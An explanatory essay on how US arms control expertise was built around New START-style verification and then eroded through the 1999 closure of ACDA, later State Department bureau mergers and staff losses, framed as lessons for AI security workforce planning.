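# The Loss of Arms Control Expertise After the Cold War and Its Lessons for AI Security Talent

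## What arms control experts knew and where they worked in 1991

Arms control means limiting weapons by agreement between states. An agreement may cap the number of missiles each side deploys, ban a kind of weapon or restrict the testing of new ones. To design, negotiate, verify and enforce such limits, a government needs people with technical, legal, military and diplomatic knowledge. In 1991, the last year of the Soviet Union, the United States had such people in several departments and agencies, in its nuclear weapons laboratories and in universities. Over the following decades it let much of their expertise decline. Other countries did the same to some extent, though the written record is mostly American. The episode now interests people who train specialists in AI security, a young field in which jobs also depend on outside money and political attention.

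Five treaties come up again and again in this history:

- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range and to admit each other's inspectors.
- START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, cut the long-range ("strategic") nuclear forces of the same two countries.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began to sign in January 1993, bans the production, stockpiling and possession of chemical weapons.
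- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear test explosions; the United States signed it but has never ratified it.
- New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026.

### One clause, from idea to inspection

A long-range missile can carry several nuclear warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that shields it as it falls through the atmosphere. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot see how many reentry vehicles are under a missile's nose cover, so a limit on warheads needs another check. In 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed on a warhead number for each existing type of missile. START negotiators then planned a quota of visits to confirm that no missile carried more, according to *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by Congress's Office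 of Technology Assessment. New START follows many of START's conventions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). Its negotiators kept the visits but used them to check the number declared for each individual missile.

Work on such a clause began before anyone met the other side. American planners first decided which limits would serve US interests, then designed a verification regime, the measures for checking that the other side complies. If they judged that a limit could not be checked well enough, they might drop it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a companion study, describes this sequence and reports that events often disrupted it. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, began studying a system for watching the fences and gates of a missile plant in late 1983. It did not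 settle on a design until late 1986, when the Defense Department wanted a full-scale demonstration within three months. Sandia also led a twelve-month effort to finish a neutron detector that would help INF Treaty inspectors distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile, which had three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which had one. At Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, engineers tested such instruments on a mock Soviet launcher loaded with imitation warheads of realistic shape, density and radiation.

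The State Department, the civilian and military sides of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) then had to negotiate with one another. They had reason to disagree about warhead counts, because Russian inspectors would gain the same rights at American bases that American inspectors gained at Russian ones. Negotiators therefore weighed each clause against the secrets inspectors might learn, and the people who ran the bases had to pay to protect those secrets. An interagency verification group worked through such proposals in the mid-1980s, while the talks were under way, and the INF and draft START treaties included much of what it proposed.

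Diplomats negotiated alongside military officers and technical advisers from the laboratories, while a team in Washington prepared their instructions and answered their questions, a job known as backstopping. Dumbacher (2026), in *Nukes Without Limits?*, mentions that the New START negotiators settled even the inspectors' flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol* lets an inspecting team bring the two rolls of tape, ten "safety approved" flashlights with spare batteries, two 30-metre measuring tapes and a hundred tamper-proof seals. The American list under START, in the U.S. Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, had allowed one roll of tape and five 30-metre measuring tapes. Such detail matters because an ordinary object can hide a sensor. Under the New START annex, the host may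 impound any item that it thinks could serve a purpose unconnected with the inspection. The host also supplies the camera and the satellite navigation receivers, and its escort takes the photographs.

Lawyers had to turn these bargains into text that both sides would read the same way years later. The warhead clause had to let the host prove the number of warheads without showing their design, so the drafters let the host cover the reentry vehicles. They defined hard, soft and combined covers, let inspectors measure the rigid ones before use, and required that the covers not hamper inspectors in establishing the number. Much of the legal skill for this work was at ACDA. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) judged the agency's expertise indispensable in treaty drafting.

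Once a treaty is in force, the parties exchange data, since inspectors can check only what the parties have declared. Under New START, each side gives the other the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of its weapons, with site diagrams drawn to scale, coordinates for every silo and a unique identifier for every missile. *New START Inspection & Escort 101*, a briefing by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), notes that inspectors plan their visits from this material. DTRA succeeded the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Defense Department set up in January 1988 to carry out INF inspections.

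For the inspection itself, each side names its people in advance. The START lists, under the U.S. Department of State's *Inspection Protocol*, gave every inspector's date and place of birth, and the other side could object to any name. New START allowed each country up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Edward Warner, who represented the Defense Secretary in the talks, told senators that the prospect of discovery would also deter cheating, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports. The annex prescribes the rest of the visit closely:

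1. The team, with at least two speakers of the host's language, lands and only then names the site it wants to see.
2. At the silo, an escort and an inspector take a satellite reading and compare it with the declared coordinates. The two "agree" if they differ by no more than 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres from north to south.
3. From the opening of the silo door, inspectors may keep the launcher's upper edge in unbroken view from within 50 metres, and the escort must show that no vehicle coming or going contains a reentry vehicle.
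4. The host's crew prepares the front section of the missile, out of sight if it wishes, and fits the covers.
5. Each inspector has at most 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, to count the covered cones.
6. If the escort declares that some other object on the missile is non-nuclear, the host must prove it, and may choose to use a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads give off neutrons.
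7. Inspectors look over the place where the crew worked, to make sure that no reentry vehicle is hidden there.

Sandia built the American radiation detectors. By early 2018 it had designed a replacement, which DTRA inspectors had just used in Russia for the first time, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018). At the end of an inspection, the chiefs of both teams sign a factual report.

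That report is part of monitoring, the collection of evidence. Verification is the judgement, from all the evidence, of whether a party is keeping the agreement. A team that counts four cones where the data list three may have found a violation, a clerical error or a dispute about what the text means. In 1991 the intelligence agencies supplied most of the information for such judgements, much of it from satellites. ACDA's verification staff gave an independent opinion, and the President and his advisers decided what to do about a suspected breach.

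### Where the experts worked

Arms control experts had plenty to do around 1991. President Bush (1991), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Annual Report*, pointed to the new treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the START and chemical weapons talks were still running. The experts worked for a scattered set of employers, only one of which was an independent agency devoted to arms control.

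Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961, and the government merged it into the State Department in 1999. Halsted, who ran its public affairs office from 1977 to 1981, writes in *Arms Proliferation Grows, But Where Are Controls?* that its legal mandate covered research, negotiation, public information and methods of inspection. Graham (2008) argues in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* that the agency belonged outside the State Department because a diplomat's first duty is good relations with other countries, and pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons does not help with that. ACDA's director could take a disagreement with the Secretary of State to the President. Dean Rust, who spent some 25 years at the agency, said in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, "We had our own seat at the table."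 Graham and Rust were both defending their old employer, though Rust added that directors seldom took such disagreements to the President.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was small. In June 1990 it had 218 authorised positions, 33 of them vacant, and about 60 more people on loan from the State and Defense Departments. Its budget for that fiscal year was $33.4 million. These figures come from *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1990), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which checks government spending for Congress. The Energy Department spent almost four times as much on verification research alone in the same fiscal year.

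| Employer | Part in the work | Size, around 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| ACDA | Legal drafting, backstopping, chemical weapons and non-proliferation policy, independent compliance opinions | 218 positions; $33.4 million |
| State Department | Most of the ambassadors who led negotiations; relations with the other parties | No separate figure |
| Defense Department | Military requirements; testing of inspection equipment through its Defense Nuclear Agency | About $35 million for verification research |
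| On-Site Inspection Agency (within Defense) | Inspections abroad, and escorts for foreign inspectors at home | Founded January 1988 |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Detectors, seals, tags, detection of nuclear tests | About $130 million for verification research, some $75 million of it on nuclear tests |
| Intelligence agencies | Satellites and other secret sources; most of the evidence on compliance | Secret |
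| Universities and think tanks | Ideas, criticism, outside advice | Foundation grants, and earlier ACDA contracts |

The budget figures for the Defense and Energy Departments come from the Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisory panel brought together people from these places. Its members included the physicist Sidney Drell of Stanford, Ashton Carter of Harvard, Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a vice president of Sandia, a former chief of the intelligence community's arms control staff and two retired generals. Universities also worked directly on the technical questions. *Arms control verification* (Tsipis, Hafemeister and Janeway, 1986) collects papers on verification technology from a 1984 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

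A network like this is hard to manage as a whole. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that "there is no one in charge" of long-term research into inspection methods, and GAO's *Arms Control* (1992) called for stronger coordination between agencies. Both comments were about research budgets, but no one was in charge of the specialists either, and each employer looked after its own, if it did so at all.

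### Knowledge that documents do not hold

Negotiators wrote down a great deal, but sociological research on the related craft of bomb design suggests that newcomers could not learn the trade by reading alone. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of nuclear weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. They argued that weapons design relies on tacit knowledge, which exists in people "rather than words, equations, or diagrams". If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and making them again would partly mean reinventing them. An article in The Independent on the same argument adds that even an experienced laboratory scientist sometimes needs face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to master a procedure. Spinardi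 (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, likewise describes people passing on skill through shared hands-on work.

The argument about tacit knowledge in bomb-making applies only partly to treaties. Making detectors is a laboratory craft much like making bombs. Negotiation is different because it produces a text, but the text leaves out why the parties chose a phrase, which proposals they had already rejected and how far the other side would really go. A participant in the INF and START process complained to the Office of Technology Assessment that laboratory studies "often reinvent the wheel or propose things that are and have been non-starters". The laboratory scientists were highly skilled but lacked knowledge of earlier rounds. Some of that knowledge was probably in classified files, in which case the obstacle was secrecy rather than tacitness. But files do not settle new disputes, and Rose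 Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, told Dumbacher that disagreements over unclear technical details are inevitable however thoroughly negotiators draft. She said talks therefore need technical experts in the room.

Some of the knowledge also belonged to the group more than to any one member. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of experts whom governments consult on complex questions. Haas (1992), in the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes how such networks help states work out their interests and identify points worth negotiating. In the same issue, Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American community of this kind largely created the shared idea and practice of nuclear arms control, which then spread to other countries. He also found that this community was made up of factions with common ground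 against their rivals. A newcomer therefore had to learn the group's shared assumptions and old quarrels as well as the physics and the law.

This expertise takes years to acquire, partly because treaties take years to negotiate. Talks on a chemical weapons ban began in 1969 and the treaty was signed in 1993, so an official would have needed 24 years to see it through from start to signing. Inspectors could rehearse, as in DTRA's training for New START, which included a mock inspection at an American bomber base. Negotiators and policy specialists had few such exercises, and ACDA did not make up for this with courses. GAO found that the agency had no formal training programme, required only an orientation for new staff, and spent an average of $202 per person on training each year, compared with $579 at other small agencies. ACDA's deputy director told the auditors that the agency was so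 small and its staff so unusual that it needed no major changes in career development. Its specialists learned on the job from colleagues who had been there longer.

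## How the arms control agency was closed and its successors merged

Much of what ACDA's specialists knew depended on the agency keeping them together. On 1 April 1999 the government closed ACDA and moved its staff into the State Department. Since then, Congress or the department has reorganized the bureaus that took over its work four times, in 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2025. Those who ordered these changes usually said that threats had changed or that offices were duplicating one another's work, and some of them had good reason.

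### Doubts and a reprieve, 1992 to 1996

The State Department's inspector general raised the first doubts about ACDA in December 1992, a year after the Soviet Union broke up, reporting that the agency "has lost ground to other agencies in recent years". Hundreds of interviews with experts had produced no consensus on what the agency should do or whether a separate one should exist. The inspector general still recommended reviving ACDA and restructuring it around highly technical work, such as dismantling the former Soviet arsenal. A favourable Stimson Center study that year also gave the new administration a reason to keep the agency.

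The State Department wanted to absorb ACDA from the start of Bill Clinton's presidency, according to the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* (1997), Spurgeon Keeny's obituary for the agency. The agency survived, and in 1993 the Senate confirmed John Holum as its director. But Keeny complains that the administration was slow to fill ACDA's senior posts and often let other agencies leave it out of their meetings.

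After the Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, State Department officials proposed that the department take over ACDA and two other foreign affairs agencies as part of Vice President Al Gore's "reinventing government" programme. Gore rejected the proposal on 3 February 1995. Six days later the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, in which Tierney (1995) urged Congress to overrule Gore. Tierney, who had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, quoted the inspector general's doubts in support.

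Tierney argued that the United States already had treaties that would take decades to carry out. He thought too little remained to negotiate to justify a separate agency with a budget of $61.2 million. He also thought it wrong to give an agency the job of advocating arms control, which is only one way of protecting a country. Yet he did not want the State Department to absorb all of ACDA. He would have given negotiations to State, treaty implementation to Defense, and nuclear testing and technical questions to Energy. Two bipartisan commissions, which ACDA's experts could staff, would have judged verification and non-proliferation free of any department's biases.

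His claim that little remained to negotiate looked weak at first. Within two years ACDA had led the diplomacy that made the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent and the talks that produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Holum fought off the State Department's plan inside the executive branch through 1995 and 1996. His most powerful opponent was Senator Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Holum recalled in the 2005 article *Looking Back* that Helms called the agency and its mission "Cold War relics".

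### What independence had meant

Holum was defending, above all, ACDA's place at interagency meetings. American policy on a treaty takes shape in these meetings, which range from working groups of specialists up to the National Security Council (NSC), where the president's senior advisers meet. ACDA's own seat at them, and its director's access to the president, also helped its lower-level staff. In *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* (2013), Holum explains that he saw such access as the way to make sure that arms control specialists took part while a policy was still being drafted.

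In the 1960s the State Department sided with friendly governments that hoped to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. ACDA, which was independent of State, kept pressing for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and President Johnson was able to choose it over the objections of major allies. If ACDA's specialists had worked for the Secretary of State, they would first have had to win the argument inside the department. President Kennedy's advisers had foreseen this problem and kept the agency out of State. They also kept it out of the Defense Department, which in Keeny's account sought security by building arms.

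ACDA's independence ensured that its views were heard, but their influence depended on who was president and who ran the agency. Keeny, a strong supporter of ACDA, concedes that its leaders in the Reagan years were as often opponents as advocates of arms control, and that the first President Bush and his Secretary of State, James Baker, dealt quickly with the collapsing Soviet Union by working with a few senior officials and bypassing everyone else.

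### The price of a treaty vote, 1997 to 1999

By 1997, Helms had won re-election, all four of ACDA's assistant director posts were empty, and Holum expected the senator to delay any nominee. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which ACDA had helped to negotiate, also needed the Senate's approval. Helms demanded the agency's dissolution in exchange for allowing a vote, according to Golan-Vilella's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*. President Clinton announced the merger in 1997, and the Senate approved the convention the same year.

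People close to these events weigh the causes differently. Holum (1999), in *Arms Control Agenda After ACDA*, a speech he gave in the agency's last week, emphasized the unfilled posts and a budget under attack. He thought a further fight would have left ACDA too weak to bargain, so he chose to negotiate while he still could. The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* (1999) adds that Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, Clinton's two Secretaries of State, were both eager to take over the agency. On that account, Helms supplied the pressure, but the administration was already half willing to give the agency up, and the State Department had wanted it for years. Congress wrote the merger into law in 1998, in provisions buried in a huge spending bill, and few people commented.

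The two-year gap between the deal and the merger gave Holum time to negotiate terms. The last point to settle was whether the new under secretary for arms control and international security could take a disagreement past the Secretary of State. The department's negotiators found the idea shocking. Holum proposed it to Albright in the car on the way to an NSC meeting, where they argued opposite sides, and she accepted it on the way back.

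The 1999 guarantees, as Holum described them at the time, were these:

- The under secretary would also be a senior adviser to the president, with authority to attend NSC meetings of cabinet members and of their deputies and to give independent views there.
- The under secretary could go directly to the president, "through the secretary of state".
- ACDA's reports on whether other countries were keeping their agreements would keep their integrity.
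- The department would create two senior legal posts for arms control and would take the lead among agencies on non-proliferation.

The access provisions were in the law, "subject to discretion", and in a presidential directive that only a president could change. Holum asked his audience to watch future presidents closely. Keeny had already predicted that such an unnatural arrangement "cannot long endure", because the State Department would control the specialists' budget, staff, lawyers and dealings with Congress. When asked how the department would preserve its memory of past treaties, Holum said this was his biggest worry. He said the merger would fail if the people who had negotiated treaties "end up writing talking points for foreign service officers", but he was confident that this would not happen.

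The arrangement worked as designed for the last twenty months of Clinton's term, and nobody repealed it afterwards. In 2001 President George W. Bush made John Bolton under secretary. Holum writes that Bolton openly disdained formal arms control, worked with officials who shared his enthusiasm for aggressive enforcement, and let the other offices languish. By 2013 Holum judged that the direct line to the president had "withered away". He quoted a Harvard study by Leon Ratz, which found it virtually impossible for the top arms control official to give the president a view that contradicted the Secretary of State's. One of his examples is the US-India nuclear agreement, though he thinks the president would almost certainly have approved it anyway.

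Holum had built the arrangement and had reason to blame others for its failure, but Schwartz and Wier, who are far friendlier to mergers, agree in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (2025) that the department never carried out the plan for a strong under secretary and kept sidelining the office. The guarantees could only help an under secretary who wanted to argue for arms control, and were useless when the under secretary was a sceptic, just as ACDA's independence had been under Reagan.

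### Three bureaus into two, 2004 to 2006

The under secretary's bureaus have often changed names, as the table shows. The table leaves out the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, which deals with arms sales and the Defense Department and has been under the same under secretary since 1999.

| Year | Reason given | Bureaus for arms control and non-proliferation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | "Reinventing government" | Arms Control; Nonproliferation |
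| 2000 | Congress feared for verification | Arms Control; Nonproliferation; Verification and Compliance |
| 2005–06 | New threats after September 2001; overlap between bureaus | International Security and Nonproliferation; Verification, Compliance and Implementation |
| 2010 | Building verification into agreements from the start | International Security and Nonproliferation; Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (later renamed Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability) |
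| 2025 | A smaller, more efficient department | Arms Control and Nonproliferation |

In 2004, five years after the merger, the department's inspectors examined the three bureaus that had grown out of ACDA. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004) praises the staff, some of whom colleagues called "national treasures", but faults the structure, in which unclear lines of authority, uneven workloads and unproductive competition held the bureaus back. That spring, at a meeting to prepare for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the under secretary, three assistant secretaries and the ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament all spoke for the United States, and foreign delegations had to work out who had the authority to speak. The department had still not agreed on an entry for the three bureaus in its Foreign Affairs Manual, which sets out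 who is responsible for what, so the bureaus had no agreed text for settling their disputes.

The work was also poorly divided among the bureaus. The non-proliferation bureau had too much, the verification bureau wanted more staff, and some people in the arms control bureau were embarrassed at how little they had to do. The inspectors called that bureau's mission "withering". The Moscow Treaty of 2002, the only new nuclear treaty since the merger, is three pages long, compared with hundreds for START, and a small group of senior officials negotiated it. Delegations that once spent months at a time in Geneva now went for a few weeks a year.

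Staff in the arms control bureau looked for other things to do. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the office that had handled the treaty took up missile defence. The bureau also claimed a role in South Asia, arguing that the problem there had become one of arms control once India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, and this caused friction with the non-proliferation bureau. The assistant secretary for arms control spent much of his time persuading governments in Latin America and the Caribbean not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court.

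This is the strongest evidence anyone produced for a merger, and it bears out part of Tierney's forecast, since the long Cold War negotiations had stopped. It does not show why they had stopped. In a January 2005 letter to members of Congress, Albright and Holum implied that the arms control bureau was idle because the administration had put little effort into arms control. Downplaying an activity was one thing, they wrote, but "disabling ourselves from ever pursuing it is quite another". The inspectors had reported that the bureau's considerable negotiating expertise was going to waste. A merger would spread the work more evenly, but it would not create new negotiations.

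The inspectors advised the department to merge the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus and to turn the verification bureau into a small specialist unit reporting directly to the Secretary. Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, set up a task force, which disbanded without agreeing on anything. He approved the merger anyway and left it to his successor, Condoleezza Rice, who backed it in February 2005. Rice said the country was in "a fundamentally new age" in which weapons might reach terrorists and smuggling networks. Holum replied that he and his colleagues had designed the bureaus with those dangers in mind. He warned that a single assistant secretary would have less time for proliferation.

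The Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved*, based on interviews with about a dozen officials, reported that a few of them suspected Bolton of wanting to weaken arms control permanently. Other officials called this baseless and said traditional treaties could not deal with terrorists or with governments that would break them.

Congress accepted the merger only on the condition that the department move some arms control offices into the verification bureau. The bureau therefore grew, although the inspectors had wanted it to shrink.

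GAO's *State Department* (2009) is an audit of how the change went. GAO compared the reorganisation with eight practices that it had drawn from successful mergers. The department had generally followed one of them, because two Secretaries of State in succession had put their names to the decision. It had partly followed two, by appointing a team to run the merger and by keeping staff informed. It had neglected the other five:

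- involving employees
- settling on principles and priorities at the outset
- setting goals and a timetable
- defining a coherent mission with measurable aims
- using performance reviews to hold people responsible for the change

The panel that ran the merger at first consisted of four political appointees, and a career official joined only after staff protested. Eight of the nine pages in the panel's working guide covered how to place staff in jobs. The department's personnel bureau had studied the bureaus' workloads the year before, but the panel never received the study.

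GAO could not establish that the merger had met its aims, because the department had never defined them well enough to measure. The merger reduced 30 offices and functions to 26. The department had promised to be less top-heavy, but its upper ranks grew overall: the number of senior executives fell from 27 to 20, while the number of staff in the rank just below rose from 64 to 80. The merger also did not relieve overworked offices. A 2006 study for the department found that 14 offices and functions had overlapping missions, on subjects from chemical weapons to missile defence. In 2009 officials were still complaining of overlap, and the manual entry was still missing.

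GAO assessed how the department managed the merger, not whether American policy on weapons got better or worse. Its main finding, "cannot demonstrate", is also weaker than "failed". One senior official told the auditors that the merger had clarified missions, for example by giving one office the strategic arms work with Russia that three had done before. Four years after the merger the United States signed New START, so the smaller structure did not prevent a large negotiation when a president wanted one. But the merger did not remove the duplicated work, even though the department had given up a separate arms control bureau for that purpose.

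### A partial reversal in 2010

The Obama administration undid part of the merger within five years. It renamed the verification bureau and gave it multilateral arms control, missile defence and space policy, along with the lead on the chemical weapons and test ban treaties. Non-proliferation and the Biological Weapons Convention stayed in the other bureau. Golan-Vilella reports that the change affected fewer than 35 of about 325 employees. The department explained that with these tasks in one bureau, specialists could design an agreement and its verification together.

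Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected that officials who negotiate a treaty should not also judge whether it can be verified. He wanted a "wall of separation" between them. Congress had fifteen days to review the plan and did not act. Holum, who did not share Lugar's politics, later raised the same objection. An official who wants to close a deal has a reason to be lenient about verification, and after 2010 the same assistant secretary often made the decisions on both negotiation and verification. The most senior official who worked only on verification and compliance was now a deputy assistant secretary, one rank lower than before.

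Both the department and Lugar had a reasonable case. New START's inspectors needed negotiators who understood inspection, and senators needed a judgement on the treaty from someone who had not written it. ACDA had kept its negotiators and verification staff in one agency but in separate bureaus.

### One bureau under a larger office, 2025

In April 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a 15 per cent cut to the State Department's domestic staff, to shrink what he called a "bloated bureaucracy". The plan reduced the department's bureaus and offices from 734 to 602 (Kimball, 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). It merged the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus under a single assistant secretary. The under secretary overseeing the merged bureau also received the bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement, and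 a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which covers cyberspace, outer space and artificial intelligence. The version sent to Congress on 29 May affected about 300 bureaus and offices (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025, *State Department Unveils Reorganization Plan*).

Current and former officials told Kimball that the merger would leave fewer senior people working on arms control, with less time for it. Schwartz and Wier, both former deputy assistant secretaries of state, disagreed. They disliked much of Rubio's plans, especially the staff cuts, but defended the merger. They argued that having two assistant secretaries instead of one would not bring agreements any closer, because the obstacle was that Russia and China did not want to negotiate seriously. The division between the bureaus was also hard to explain to foreigners, since both had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral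 nuclear affairs, an overlap that two reorganisations had failed to remove.

More broadly, they argued that the under secretary needed more power within the State Department. Regional bureaus dominate the department because they manage relations with whole countries, and officials of both parties had often bypassed the under secretary by giving important negotiations to special envoys. If the under secretary controlled military aid, police training and counterterrorism money, Washington could tie a country's security assistance to its conduct on non-proliferation, and colleagues would find the office harder to ignore. They thought a stronger under secretary might have prevented the Biden administration's decision, in its last days, to take three Indian nuclear bodies off an export control list.

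Schwartz and Wier attached conditions. The under secretary needed a bigger personal staff, because even the next-smallest under secretary's office was almost 50 percent larger. The office also had to attract good Foreign Service officers, and Congress had to press the department to keep its specialists. They wrote that how well the department supported those people would "matter much more" than whether it merged the bureaus.

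In July 2025 the State Department laid off about 1,350 people. The cuts eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025). MPR News (2025) reported that a group of former ambassadors called the layoffs "an act of vandalism".

The under secretary did get the larger office. Thomas DiNanno, who now holds the post, told senators in March 2026 that he oversaw five bureaus and a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, called the merger "long overdue" and said that the old bureaus had often been at odds. He listed the new bureau's early successes:

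- One agreement on civil nuclear cooperation had come into force, and talks on five more were complete.
- Visa refusals to protect sensitive technology had more than doubled in 2025.
- Diplomats had made over 100 formal requests to other governments to stop shipments that could help build illicit missiles.

These results concern non-proliferation, export control and nuclear trade. On limits to nuclear arsenals, DiNanno could report only that the United States was "in the process of engaging" the other nuclear powers. New START had expired the month before.

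So the office has grown as Schwartz and Wier hoped, while the department has cut the staff whose support they thought mattered more. It is too early to say whether the under secretary has gained influence over presidential decisions. An absence of new treaties would not prove the merger wrong, since Schwartz and Wier blamed Moscow and Beijing for the lack of them from the start. The clearest risk, which Kimball's officials raised, is that one person now answers for drug cartels, terrorism, arms sales, cyberspace and nuclear weapons, and the first few produce emergencies more often.

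### Proposals to bring the agency back

Keeny wrote in 1997 that if the merger failed, a later president would have to resurrect ACDA. Several people have since proposed ways to do so. In *Fact Sheet on Strengthening Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, Reif (2008) gave the next president several options. The boldest was an independent agency with its own seat at the NSC. Another was a semi-independent agency inside the State Department, modeled on the National Nuclear Security Administration in the Energy Department. The more modest options were to restore the under secretary's seat at NSC meetings or appoint special advisers in the White House. Reif warned that a new agency would require legislation and probably take several years.

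President Obama chose an adviser and appointed a White House coordinator for non-proliferation. Holum thought this was far from enough. President Eisenhower had tried something similar in the 1950s, when the government was much smaller, and it had not worked even then because an adviser without staff or budget cannot direct a department that has them.

In 2013, Holum favored an independent agency that would get its administrative services from the State Department or another body, with funding that the host could not cut. He no longer believed that enforcing the 1999 plan would be enough, since the department "had a fair test" and failed it. No president or Congress has taken up his idea. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5247* (2025), introduced that September, would write the enlarged office into law under an Under Secretary for International Security Affairs, who would report to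 the Secretary of State. Arms control would be one of the under secretary's several duties and would no longer appear in the title.

A new agency would not restore everything ACDA had. Holum thought parts of it were probably beyond recovery, including the general counsel's office, with its complete record of past negotiations and its knowledge of what each treaty's terms meant. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (December 2026) adds trained staff, working routines, professional relationships and the capacity to prepare for talks before they begin. The association also reported that month that China, Russia and the United States were to discuss nuclear risk reduction.

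## Why technical specialists left government and were not replaced

In May and June 2008 Senator Daniel Akaka, who chaired a subcommittee on the federal workforce, held two hearings on the T bureaus, the State Department bureaus that had taken over ACDA's work. In May, three former officials described a gradual loss of specialists, which they blamed partly on the department's career rules. Two serving officials responded in June and conceded more than they may have intended. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published the transcript as *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation* (2009). Two later, sudden losses of specialists, in 2018 and 2025, had other causes.

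### A ladder with fewer rungs

The State Department has two career systems. Foreign Service officers are diplomats who change posts every two or three years, while civil servants tend to stay in one job for a long time. ACDA had relied on civil servants. Norman Wulf, a deputy assistant director there from 1985 to 1999, told Akaka that a civil servant with 20 years on one subject was fundamentally different from a diplomat who had taken it up the year before.

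A civil servant can rise only when a higher post is open. A treaty specialist could hope to direct an office, and some directors held senior executive rank, the top tier of the career civil service. Both became harder to attain after ACDA closed. Wulf, Rust and Ward (2008) wrote *Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State* for a volunteer task force of former officials. They found that the department had cut the number of senior executive posts in its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and had given several directorships to Foreign Service officers.

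Dean Rust, one of the three, had retired a few weeks after the 2005 merger of the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus. He described the merger in *Reorganization Run Amok*, published by the Arms Control Association. Civil servants had led all the offices that handled the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. The merger combined some of these offices and took duties away from others, and the department then reclassified their leadership posts as Foreign Service posts. A specialist there could now rise no higher than deputy to a diplomat who would soon move on.

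According to GAO's staffing figures, for every senior executive the department had about 2.4 people in the rank just below before the merger and four by 2008. This is a rough measure, because some people in the lower rank were diplomats with their own promotion system. The department had a reason to cut senior positions, since its inspector general had found in 2004 that having too many managers left junior civil servants with poor prospects of promotion. But the merger removed senior positions while adding people just below them, so it probably lengthened the wait for promotion.

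Leon Ratz, then a recent graduate of Harvard's Kennedy School, argued in *Organizing for Arms Control* (2013) that the loss of ACDA had weakened the government's ability to analyse weapons problems and make decisions about them. He drew on case studies and wide-ranging interviews. He traced the loss of experts partly to the shrinking number of senior posts and partly to the growing share of those posts that went to diplomats. He called this a "crowding out" of technical expertise and warned that the State Department could lose much of its institutional memory.

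Holum, ACDA's last director, agreed with him and said the practice came from a belief among managers at State that a skilled generalist could master any topic. They therefore thought scientists should draft talking points and answer questions while diplomats led the talks. Holum thought an expert could learn to negotiate more easily than a generalist on a three-year posting could learn arms control. The managers' belief also tends to go untested, because nobody finds out whether experts can lead a delegation if they never do.

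### Diplomats who specialised

Handing the posts to diplomats might have worked if good diplomats had wanted them. In June, Patricia McNerney, the acting head of the merged bureau, explained why most did not. Regional bureaus control hiring at embassies, so ambitious officers in Washington look for jobs in those bureaus, where they will meet the people who decide on their next posting abroad. They would not make those connections by spending two years on missile technology.

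Andrew Semmel, a deputy assistant secretary from 2003 to 2007, said in his written statement to the May hearing, *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation* (2008), that diplomats who served repeatedly in bureaus like his were generally slower to win promotion and frequently left early. He had seen several good officers leave for this reason. Holum names diplomats who contributed decisively to arms control, among them Stephen Ledogar, who was ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, and says that the careers of people like them often stalled while equally talented colleagues kept rising.

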